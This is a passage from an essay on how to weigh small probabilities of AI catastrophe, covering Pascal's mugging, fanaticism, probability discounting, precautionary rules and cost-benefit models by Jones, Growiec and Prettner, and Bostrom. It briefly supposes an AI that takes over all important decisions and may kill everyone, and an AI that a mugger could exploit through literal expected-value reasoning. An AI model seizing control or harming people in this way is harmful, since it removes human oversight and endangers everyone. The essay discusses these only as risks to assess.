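One way Ord and colleagues suggest to reduce the chance of error is to test the reasoning on smaller and more common disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do something like this by asking about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2035. That implies about a 31% chance by 2035, so if no such event happened by then, it would be only weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. It would take many such questions, with nearer dates, to show whose judgement deserves trust.

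Another suggestion is to split the assessors into two teams that take turns criticising each other's work. One team tries to estimate the risk objectively, while the other tries to demonstrate a danger. This guards against people's tendency to find the answer they hoped for, which can affect both a company that wants to release a product and a campaigner who wants to stop it.

The best protection against a wrong estimate is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, since both would have to fail. Independent arguments are hard to find for AI risk because many of the people giving estimates have read the same books, surveys and headlines. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in his title matches the median of the latest survey of researchers,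 but Kauk warns that the models are probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Human experts read those polls too, so a thousand people who say 10% may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent estimates would.

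## Deciding whether a small probability may be ignored

Two people who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe may still disagree about whether it deserves attention, because they follow different rules for small probabilities. The rules mostly lead to the same conclusions about likely dangers, but the conclusions diverge as the probability falls.

To compare these rules, imagine a danger that would kill all eight billion people alive, and a precaution that would certainly remove it but kill 1,000 people. Someone who follows *expected value* weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best average. Someone who uses *probability discounting* does the same, but counts any probability below a threshold as zero. Someone who follows *maximin* ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has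 proposed a precautionary rule for catastrophes that gives extra weight to the worst case but still considers costs.

| | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the precaution | 800 million | 80 million | 8,000 | Less than a billionth of one |
| Expected value, counting people alive now | Act | Act | Act | Ignore |
| Expected value, counting 10³⁰ future people too | Act | Act | Act | Act |
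| Discounting below 1 in 10,000 | Act | Act | Ignore | Ignore |
| Discounting below 1 in 2 quadrillion | Act | Act | Act | Ignore |
| Maximin | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| Sunstein's rule | Act | Act | Probably act | Ignore |

The figure of 10³⁰ is invented and represents everyone who might live if humanity survives. Both thresholds come from real proposals, and the discounting rows count only people alive now. At 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the precaution is worth taking under every rule. At least half of the AI researchers in the latest surveys gave probabilities in that range or higher, so they would need some other reason to ignore the danger, such as a precaution that costs far more than this one or does not work.

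### Expected value and the mugger

To find an option's expected value, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain, a person lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected value = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + …

By this rule, saving ten lives for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss that saves either nine or eleven. People who prefer the certainty are *risk-averse*. *Expected utility theory* can allow for this preference by letting each additional life or dollar add a little less value than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of how to choose means to an end, but lists unbounded value among four major challenges to it.

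A common argument for using expected value is that if people face the same gamble often enough, their average result will almost certainly be close to the gamble's expected value. But if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, a large enough outcome can outweigh any improbability, and someone could exploit that.

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger.

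The stranger is almost certainly lying. But suppose the chance that he is telling the truth is a decimal point, followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying that by 3^^^^3 still gives practically 3^^^^3 expected deaths, against a cost of five dollars. A lower probability would not help much, because the stranger can always name a bigger number. The formal methods that Yudkowsky considers assign lower probabilities to hypotheses with longer descriptions, but 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to describe, so the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

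Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. He worried about an AI that followed the rule literally, because it would lack the instinct that something had gone wrong.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to bargain with Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers to bring back double that sum the next day, then raises the offer to ten times and finally 2,000 times the sum. Pascal refuses each time, explaining that the more the man promises, the less likely he is to deliver. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 happy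 days, less the one that the wallet is worth. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Pascal had a good reason for refusing the 2,000-fold return, and he could have kept using it. If his probability fell at least as fast as the promised reward rose, no promise would ever be worth paying for. But a probability that falls this steeply for every possible claim is hard to justify. Pascal might also have replied that some other magician could be planning to reward people who keep their wallets. Yudkowsky accepts a similar answer to Pascal's own wager about God, since there are many possible gods. But he points out that with finite stakes the possibilities would have to cancel exactly, because any tiny difference left over, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would still determine the choice.

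### Why some philosophers accept fanaticism

Anyone who follows expected value and puts no limit on value must accept *fanaticism*, the view that any sure good, however great, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. *In defense of fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2020) illustrates this with a choice between two charities. A gift of $2,000 to one will certainly save a person from malaria. The other does speculative physics that has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson is as drawn to the malaria charity as anyone, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

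Beckstead and Thomas make the case with a story. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only a thousandth, so each looks worth taking. The man makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

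Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond, and each has a drawback. A *reckless* theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, implies that every swap in the series is worth making. A *timid* theory implies that some swap should be refused, however much the devil adds to the prize. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

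Timidity seems sensible, but it implies that a long series of clear improvements can leave a gamble no better than it was at the start. Suppose that, according to a timid theory, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. A raffle offers a 10% chance of drawing a golden ticket, which sets off a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers a new machine that saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it fails and saves only 999. The next machine fails equally often, but saves 100,000 when it works and 998 when it fails. Each machine is clearly better than the one before. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails, so the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. The theory ranks this raffle no higher than the original.

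Timid theories also make decisions depend on remote events. If value has an upper limit, how much good a rescue does today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, which depends on how many people have lived happily elsewhere, such as in ancient Egypt or other galaxies. Wilkinson finds it absurd that a person might need to study Egyptology before deciding whom to help.

He also argues that people who reject fanaticism face a dilemma about scale. Suppose someone prefers saving one life for certain to a 90% chance of saving two. It would be strange for that preference to flip if both numbers of lives were multiplied by a million. But people who reject fanaticism can avoid such flips only by accepting that, at some point, an astronomical prize is no better than a trivial one whose probability is greater by an arbitrarily small amount.

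The paradox also has a version for losses, which is the one relevant to catastrophes. Someone who is timid about losses will sometimes refuse a deal that would greatly reduce the severity of possible suffering, because it would also make that suffering very slightly more probable. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to defend. If there were a limit on how bad things can get, further years of suffering would eventually hardly matter, which they doubt.

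Accepting fanaticism has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas discuss the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Every possible result is finite, so the gamble is better than any of them, and a player would want to swap any winnings for another turn. A fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to a certain finite one, however large. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that in practice such a person would have to spend their life chasing tiny probabilities of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible.

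Wilkinson answers the charge that fanaticism is simply incredible by arguing that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the devil's offers, arguing in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can do without decision theory where it leads to paradox, as they did for most of history.

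His advice is reasonable for prizes of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but it doesn't help much in deciding when the tool starts to become unreliable. The devil's story at least shows that it takes many swaps to reach the extreme cases. The ticket still has a 1 in 20 chance of working after about 3,000 swaps, and a one in a million chance after about 13,800. So a person can refuse the last 30,000 swaps and still take a 5% risk of catastrophe seriously.

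### Rounding down to zero

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith defended a version of this idea in 2014, and Bradley Monton named it *Nicolausian discounting* in 2019. Everyday life seems to support it. Another philosopher, Martin Smith, observes that when he considers a short, familiar drive, he doesn't think about whether he might cause a fatal accident. He treats the risk as *de minimis*, too small to enter into the decision.

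Nicholas Smith, as Wilkinson reports his argument, says that nobody can calculate every probability with perfect precision, so any workable rule must tolerate small errors. Everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so he concludes that they may also ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the rule "ignore anything below the margin" needs a margin of error too. If people may ignore probabilities below one in a million, they may ignore those below two in a million, then three, and eventually all of them. Smith favours a flexible version, in which the threshold can drop below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes. That version is compatible with fanaticism, so it would not rule out giving in to the mugger.

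Monton argues that the long-run argument for expected value assumes many repetitions, which people don't have time for because they only live once. Someone who took a one-in-a-million gamble every day for sixty years would have only about a 2% chance of ever winning. Wilkinson thinks this is a good reason for caution with one's own life but a weaker one in ethics, because many people make decisions that affect the world, and if they all take good long shots, some will succeed. His reply is more convincing for separate gambles, such as medical research projects, than for human extinction, which is a single gamble that everybody shares and nobody can repeat.

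The obvious difficulty for discounters is where to set the threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which such men usually ignored. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times higher than Monton's, so a discounter who says that AI risk is "below the threshold" tells us very little without giving the number. Under Monton's threshold, Pascal could just about have ignored the mugger's offer, with its probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, but not a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction.

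Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities has strange implications for probabilities close to it. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability very slightly below the threshold would be no better than creating a single life with a probability very slightly above it. A discounter could reply that speed limits are also arbitrary but still useful, or that the threshold is a blurred region. That makes the jump less glaring, but discounters would still have to accept long shots just above the region, which are hardly less objectionable than the ones they reject just below it.

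Whether a probability falls below the threshold also depends on how finely an analyst divides the outcomes. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and an analyst describes 1,000 equally likely ways it could happen, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. Someone who applies Buffon's threshold to each scenario separately can ignore all of them, and so ignore the whole 5%. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that no discounting rule can avoid this dependence on how people divide up the possibilities.

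Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved rule, *tail discounting*. The discounter ranks the outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores only the extreme ends, up to a total probability equal to the threshold. The thousand scenarios are all at the bad end and have a total probability of 5%, so they now count. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

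Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can also make a person's choices inconsistent. Suppose a discounter ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and faces a 1-in-8,000 chance of ruin. They will pay for insurance, because the chance is above their threshold. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether they face the danger at all. Before the toss, their chance of ruin is 1 in 16,000, so they would give the insurance away. If the coin then landed badly, they would pay to get it back. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that inconsistencies of this type expose discounters to *money pumps*, series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the person worse off for certain.

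Small risks can also add up. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignored any chance of one in a million or less. If many reactors each had many parts with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the engineers would soon have taken that risk a million times, and there would be a catastrophe. Similarly, hardly any drive is dangerous enough to worry about, yet about 40,000 people die on American roads every year. An AI company that released 1,000 systems, each with an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a disaster, would have a nearly 5% chance of causing at least one.

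Everyone ignores some small probabilities daily, and none of this proves that they never should. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* supports the practice by appealing to the limits of human knowledge, and acknowledges objections about ignored outcomes and arbitrary thresholds. Someone who ignores small probabilities can avoid the worst mistakes by adding up the probability of a harm across all the ways and occasions it could happen before comparing the total with the threshold.

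### Precautionary rules

Some people would rather not rely on probabilities when the possible harm is catastrophic. The *precautionary principle* offers an alternative, though the name covers rules of very different strength. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. This version leaves open how probable the damage must be. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. The scientists who assessed mirror life recommended a similar rule for mirror bacteria.

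Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, would forbid everything, because every option carries risks. A regulator who blocks nuclear power may get more coal smoke, and one who delays a drug to look for side effects may let patients die waiting. People usually miss this because they apply the principle only to the danger they already have in mind.

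Maximin has a similar weakness. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago. The New Yorker would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Someone who follows maximin must take the dull job, however safe the airline. Defenders of maximin therefore usually limit it to *deep uncertainty*, in which nobody can give even rough probabilities, and to cases where the possible gains from gambling are small compared with the possible losses. AI doesn't clearly meet either condition. Estimates of the risk are poor, but an estimate between 1% and 10% is still a rough probability, and Russell himself puts the potential benefits in the quadrillions of dollars.

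Sunstein's own rule for catastrophes is more moderate. He would have regulators start from expected value and then add a margin, like the premium people pay for insurance. He thinks they should give the worst case more weight if its probability is unknown, but also consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own.

The last condition is important for AI because a government might have to threaten war to enforce a worldwide ban, or set up a surveillance system that could become a permanent tyranny. A ban might also drive research into secret laboratories, or deprive people of tools they need against a pandemic. Suppose a policy lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 3% but adds a 1% chance of an equally bad war. The total risk falls by only one percentage point, and if the added chance of war were 3%, the policy would increase the total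 risk. A follower of maximin would have no reason to prefer either policy to the other, or to doing nothing, because the worst outcome is equally bad in all three cases.

This objection is a reason to compare the risks of acting with those of not acting, but it does not justify assuming that the precaution is more dangerous. Someone who fears that a ban would lead to tyranny should explain how that could happen and roughly how likely it is, just as someone who fears superintelligence should.

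### The chance of disaster and the chance of preventing it

People often fail to distinguish the chance that a catastrophe will happen from the chance that a particular effort will prevent it, though the two can differ enormously.

Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone is 5%, and a $2 billion research programme would reduce it to 4.9%. The programme then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If it pays for 10,000 years of researchers' time, and each year contributes equally, a researcher who works on it for a year has a 1-in-10-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. A donor who gives $2,000 pays for a millionth of the programme and has a 1-in-a-billion chance.

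| | Probability | Expected lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe happens | 1 in 20 | 400 million |
| The programme prevents it | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| One researcher's year prevents it | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| A $2,000 donation prevents it | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

All these figures are invented, and real efforts do not divide so neatly. The chance of making a difference should also be a net figure. If the programme had a 3-in-1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 2-in-1,000 chance of causing it (for instance, by speeding up dangerous research), the net chance would be the same 1 in 1,000.

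Someone who follows expected value can use this table without difficulty, comparing the donor's eight expected lives with the roughly one life that the same $2,000 would save from malaria in Wilkinson's simplified example. Precautionary rules are meant for governments, so they apply to the programme but offer the donor little guidance.

This case is harder for discounters. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, each researcher's contribution is small enough to ignore, although the programme as a whole is not. All 10,000 researchers could therefore decide that their own work was pointless, and the programme would never happen even though it is worthwhile under the same rule. With Monton's threshold, none of the contributions is small enough to ignore.

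*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) examines this problem for *longtermism*, the view that the far future matters most morally. According to *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, Kosonen distinguishes the argument that extinction is too improbable to matter from the argument that anyone's chance of preventing it is too small to matter. She rejects both and holds that longtermism survives even if people discount small probabilities.

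It would be a mistake to ignore the possibility of an AI catastrophe because one researcher is unlikely to prevent it. Voting is a familiar comparison. The average voter in an American presidential election has something like a 1-in-60-million chance of casting the deciding vote, but few would conclude that the result is unimportant. Most people do not think the small chance makes voting irrational either, though their reasons may have nothing to do with expected value, since many vote out of duty or to express a view.

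The reverse mistake is to argue that any effort against the catastrophe must be worthwhile because the catastrophe has a 5% probability. That probability makes the problem large, but it is no evidence that a particular programme works, and a useless programme has no expected benefit however large the problem is.

### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

Critics sometimes dismiss concern about AI as a Pascal's mugging, an argument that uses enormous stakes to get people to act on a negligible probability. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued this way in *Vox* in 2015. He wrote that nobody could know whether giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reduced the chance of extinction by a minuscule amount or a vastly smaller one, and that with enough future lives at stake, the difference decided whether the donation was brilliant or worthless.

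In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour imagines a mugger who meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. The mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future rather than magic, and on the realistic but extremely small chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's fate. If the future could contain 10³⁰ people, even a one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving it by buying someone a drink would be worth ten billion lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts this type of argument for AI research needs to explain why it doesn't also justify buying the pint.

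The entry *Pascal's mugging* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the case for reducing existential risk as no different in kind from the case for voting, and objects that people use the term "Pascal's mugging" for anything with high stakes, whatever its probability. Yudkowsky, who coined the term, also thinks critics misapply it. He has told people who worry about extinction not to argue from tiny probabilities at all, because some efforts have a moderate chance of success and people should support those. He adds that an argument that works for any probability, however tiny, no longer depends on what the world is like.

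Much of this dispute comes from confusing the probability of an AI disaster with the probability that a single donation would help. Price is right that people's estimates of the first are far from tiny, but Matthews was writing about the second. To judge either one, it helps to know roughly how small a probability must be for an argument to count as a Pascal's mugging.

One way to find that point is to leave out future generations and ask whether saving the people alive today would be reason enough to act. A 1-in-8-billion chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of one life, so preventing it is still reasonable if that costs no more than saving one life by other means. At a lower probability, the same spending can be justified only by counting future people in numbers that nobody can check, or some other gigantic stake, and the mugger's argument relies on such stakes.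 In general, the charge of Pascal's mugging starts to apply when the probability that a precaution makes a difference falls below the number of lives the same money could save elsewhere, divided by eight billion. If the money could save 1,000 lives elsewhere, the threshold is 1 in 8 million.

This line is a judgement, and a longtermist could object that future people matter too. They may, but a case that works without counting them doesn't require anyone to accept fanaticism.

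By this test, concern about an AI catastrophe is not a Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about 30 million times higher than 1 in 8 billion. A sceptic who thinks the true figure is below 1 in 8 billion can still call it one, but would have to be almost certain that their own argument contained no serious mistake.

Particular requests for money or effort need to be judged separately. In the invented example, the $2,000 donation had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is eight times the threshold. If the programme were a hundred times less effective, the same donation would fall well below it. Nobody can measure such chances accurately. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take expected-value estimates of this type literally, because a spectacular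 figure based on weak evidence is probably wrong. A donor can reasonably ask what a project is meant to achieve, how anyone would know whether it had worked, and whether it would still be worth funding if only the people alive today counted.

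## Deciding how much precaution a given probability justifies

Someone who accepts that an AI catastrophe deserves concern might fund an investigation, pay for safeguards, delay a project or stop it for good. The last of these could cost a million times as much as the first, so a probability that easily justifies an investigation may come nowhere near justifying a ban. If expected value is the right guide, every response has to meet the same break-even condition:

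fall in probability × loss > cost

A safeguard's value depends only on how many percentage points it takes off the risk, so cutting a risk from 5% to 4.9% is worth as much as cutting one from 0.2% to 0.1%.

### Putting a price on the loss

Governments routinely put a monetary value on safety. American agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million and on average prevent one death. The agencies estimate what people will pay mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5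 million. Such figures rise with prices and incomes, so $10 million is now on the low side.

At $10 million each, the lives of 335 million Americans are worth $3.35 quadrillion. Reducing the probability that everyone dies by one in a million is worth about $3.4 billion to the United States alone. The costs in this table are hypothetical, but the last column is calculated from them.

| Response | Cost | Smallest fall in the risk that would justify it |
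|---|---|---|
| Investigate | $30 million | 1 in 110 million |
| Pay for safeguards | $10 billion | 1 in 335,000 |
| Delay | $300 billion | 1 in 11,000 |
| Stop | $30 trillion | 1 in 110 |

An investigation reduces the risk only if somebody acts on the findings, so the first row depends on the others.

The method becomes unreliable as the risk grows. No country could pay $3.35 quadrillion, which is more than a hundred times what the United States produces in a year. The economist Charles Jones points out that, at $10 million per life, avoiding even a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person, about $85,000. People who had already given up most of their income would pay less for each further reduction in risk.

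Stopping also means giving up whatever the technology would have provided. Russell put the present value of general-purpose AI at $13.5 quadrillion. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. If *p* is the probability that AI kills everyone, abandoning it for ever is better than going ahead when

*p* × 80 > (1 − *p*) × 13.5

which means when *p* is above about 14%. This is a crude sum. It applies an American price to everyone, although people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, and it leaves out future generations. It also compares stopping with carrying on regardless. If safeguards could bring a 15% risk down to 5% at a modest cost, a permanent stop would have to justify itself by the remaining 5%, and on these figures it could not.

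### The ordinary case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's method to a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. An average American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

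They then choose figures that make the package look worse. They value each life at $7 million, assume the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years, and discount that benefit by 7% a year. The benefit is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans who are alive now, so the package would pass a cost-benefit test even if nobody cared about later generations or other countries.

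The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This restates the assumption, though it sounds plausible. On the cautious figures, the package would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. There is far more room on their preferred figures, which give benefits of more than 20 times the cost.

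Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance, a very small share of the total spending. Most of the rest goes to detecting and preventing pandemics. By their cautious method, the $10 billion would be well spent if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. A sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this decade at 1 in 1,000 could accept this spending if the research would remove at least a sixty-fifth of that risk.

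Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their case for precaution. They argue that if the loss of trillions of possible lives counted in full, governments would have to impose extreme sacrifices, such as cutting medical care and pensions to build sealed underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject such sacrifices, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much smaller ones that self-interested people have a reason to accept.

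### How much to spend, according to Jones

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output while avoiding it. Nobody knows whether that was the right amount, but it suggests that a similar risk from AI could justify similar sums.

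In Jones's model, people give up some of their income for ten years to reduce the risk that AI then kills everyone. That risk is 1% if they spend nothing. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. With these assumptions, and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. He also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, either because the risk was very low or because spending did little to reduce it.

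These results seem too high by the paper's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' income and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the years an average person has left when the danger arrives at roughly 120 years' consumption. That reduction of 0.33 percentage points is therefore worth 0.4 years' consumption, about a quarter of its cost. The equations appear to count ten years of spending as one. If all ten are counted, optimal spending in the same model is zero when the risk is 1%, about 8% of GDP when it is 5%, and 15.8% when it is 10%.

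So the correction matters most to people who think the risk is around 1%. Anyone who accepts the medians of 5% and 10% from the surveys of AI researchers still gets a very large number if spending would work as well as Jones assumes, though nobody has good evidence about whether it would. In his discussion of the paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs but praised Jones for not abandoning an important problem for lack of data.

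### How much risk to accept in return for growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether people should build AI that could cause human extinction. They imagine a planner who acts for humanity and chooses between two futures. In the first, people keep control and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the second, AI takes over all the important decisions. It may kill everyone at once, but if it doesn't, the economy grows by 30% a year indefinitely. Under their preferred assumptions, the planner should choose the second future only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

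That threshold depends heavily on θ (theta), the number economists use to describe how quickly extra wealth loses its value. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals behave. The planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction with θ at 1, but only about 0.001% with θ at 2.

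A second assumption matters almost as much. The model needs a level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, as if someone with $47,000 a year would find life barely worth living on $1 a year. With θ at 1.5, such a person has 99.5% of the wellbeing that any amount of wealth could provide. Growth would add almost nothing to that, so hardly any risk is worth taking for it. The last column below uses the same equations but sets the level at a hundredth of today's consumption.

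| θ | Tolerable risk of extinction, as published | Tolerable risk with the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner warn that their results are extremely sensitive to θ and that its application to extinction is largely unexplored. The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to policy on its own. Even 6%, however, is below the risk many AI researchers report.

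Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to be safe if an AI takeover were coming anyway. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction at the takeover and, if humanity survives that, a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. People should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove both risks. Setting θ to 1 lowers this figure by making the planner less cautious, but the $1-a-year assumption raises it. More importantly, the figure is the most that would be worth paying for a perfect remedy. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety, but this follows only if some research would reduce the risk by enough to repay its cost, which their calculation assumes.

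Neither calculation counts the lives that AI might save. Jones had considered them in a 2024 paper on an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. An extra car means little to someone who already has ten, but an extra decade of healthy life is still worth about as much as the decade before it. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, adds that people could pause to make AI safer and that the economy could grow without it. Both possibilities weaken the case for accepting a high risk now, because they make the alternative more attractive.

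### What waiting costs

Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for haste. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when

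(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below 97%.

This is more than 300 times the risk that Growiec and Prettner would tolerate, mainly because Bostrom expects AI to extend life enormously and counts only the people alive today, all of whom will otherwise die. Under his formula, the limit falls to 33% if AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, and to about 44% if it adds the 1,400 years but people discount the future by 3% a year.

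The 97% also comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, which is not the choice that most advocates of caution propose. Bostrom goes on to model delay. Waiting lets researchers make AI safer, but some people die in the meantime. If *r* is the risk now, *s* is the risk after another year of safety research, and *m* is the share of people who die in that year, waiting increases the number who reach a safe future when

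(1 − *s*) × (1 − *m*) > 1 − *r*

Bostrom's 40 years of remaining life correspond to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. At that rate, if the risk from AI is now 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 2.3 percentage points. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The constant rate matches life expectancy but overstates deaths in the next few years, because most people are not yet old. At the real death rate, the delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.7 points.

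For someone whose main concern is humanity's survival, ordinary deaths hardly affect the decision about when to launch advanced AI. The main danger of delay is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, destroys civilisation first. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by just 0.1 percentage points. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these two dangers and still finds that humanity could reasonably accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder adds that selfish people who want to live longer should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might encourage some of them to launch sooner.

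In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is usually to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. This is a guess, since nobody has done that research yet. The strategy also depends on developers stopping when continuing would be most profitable, and he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

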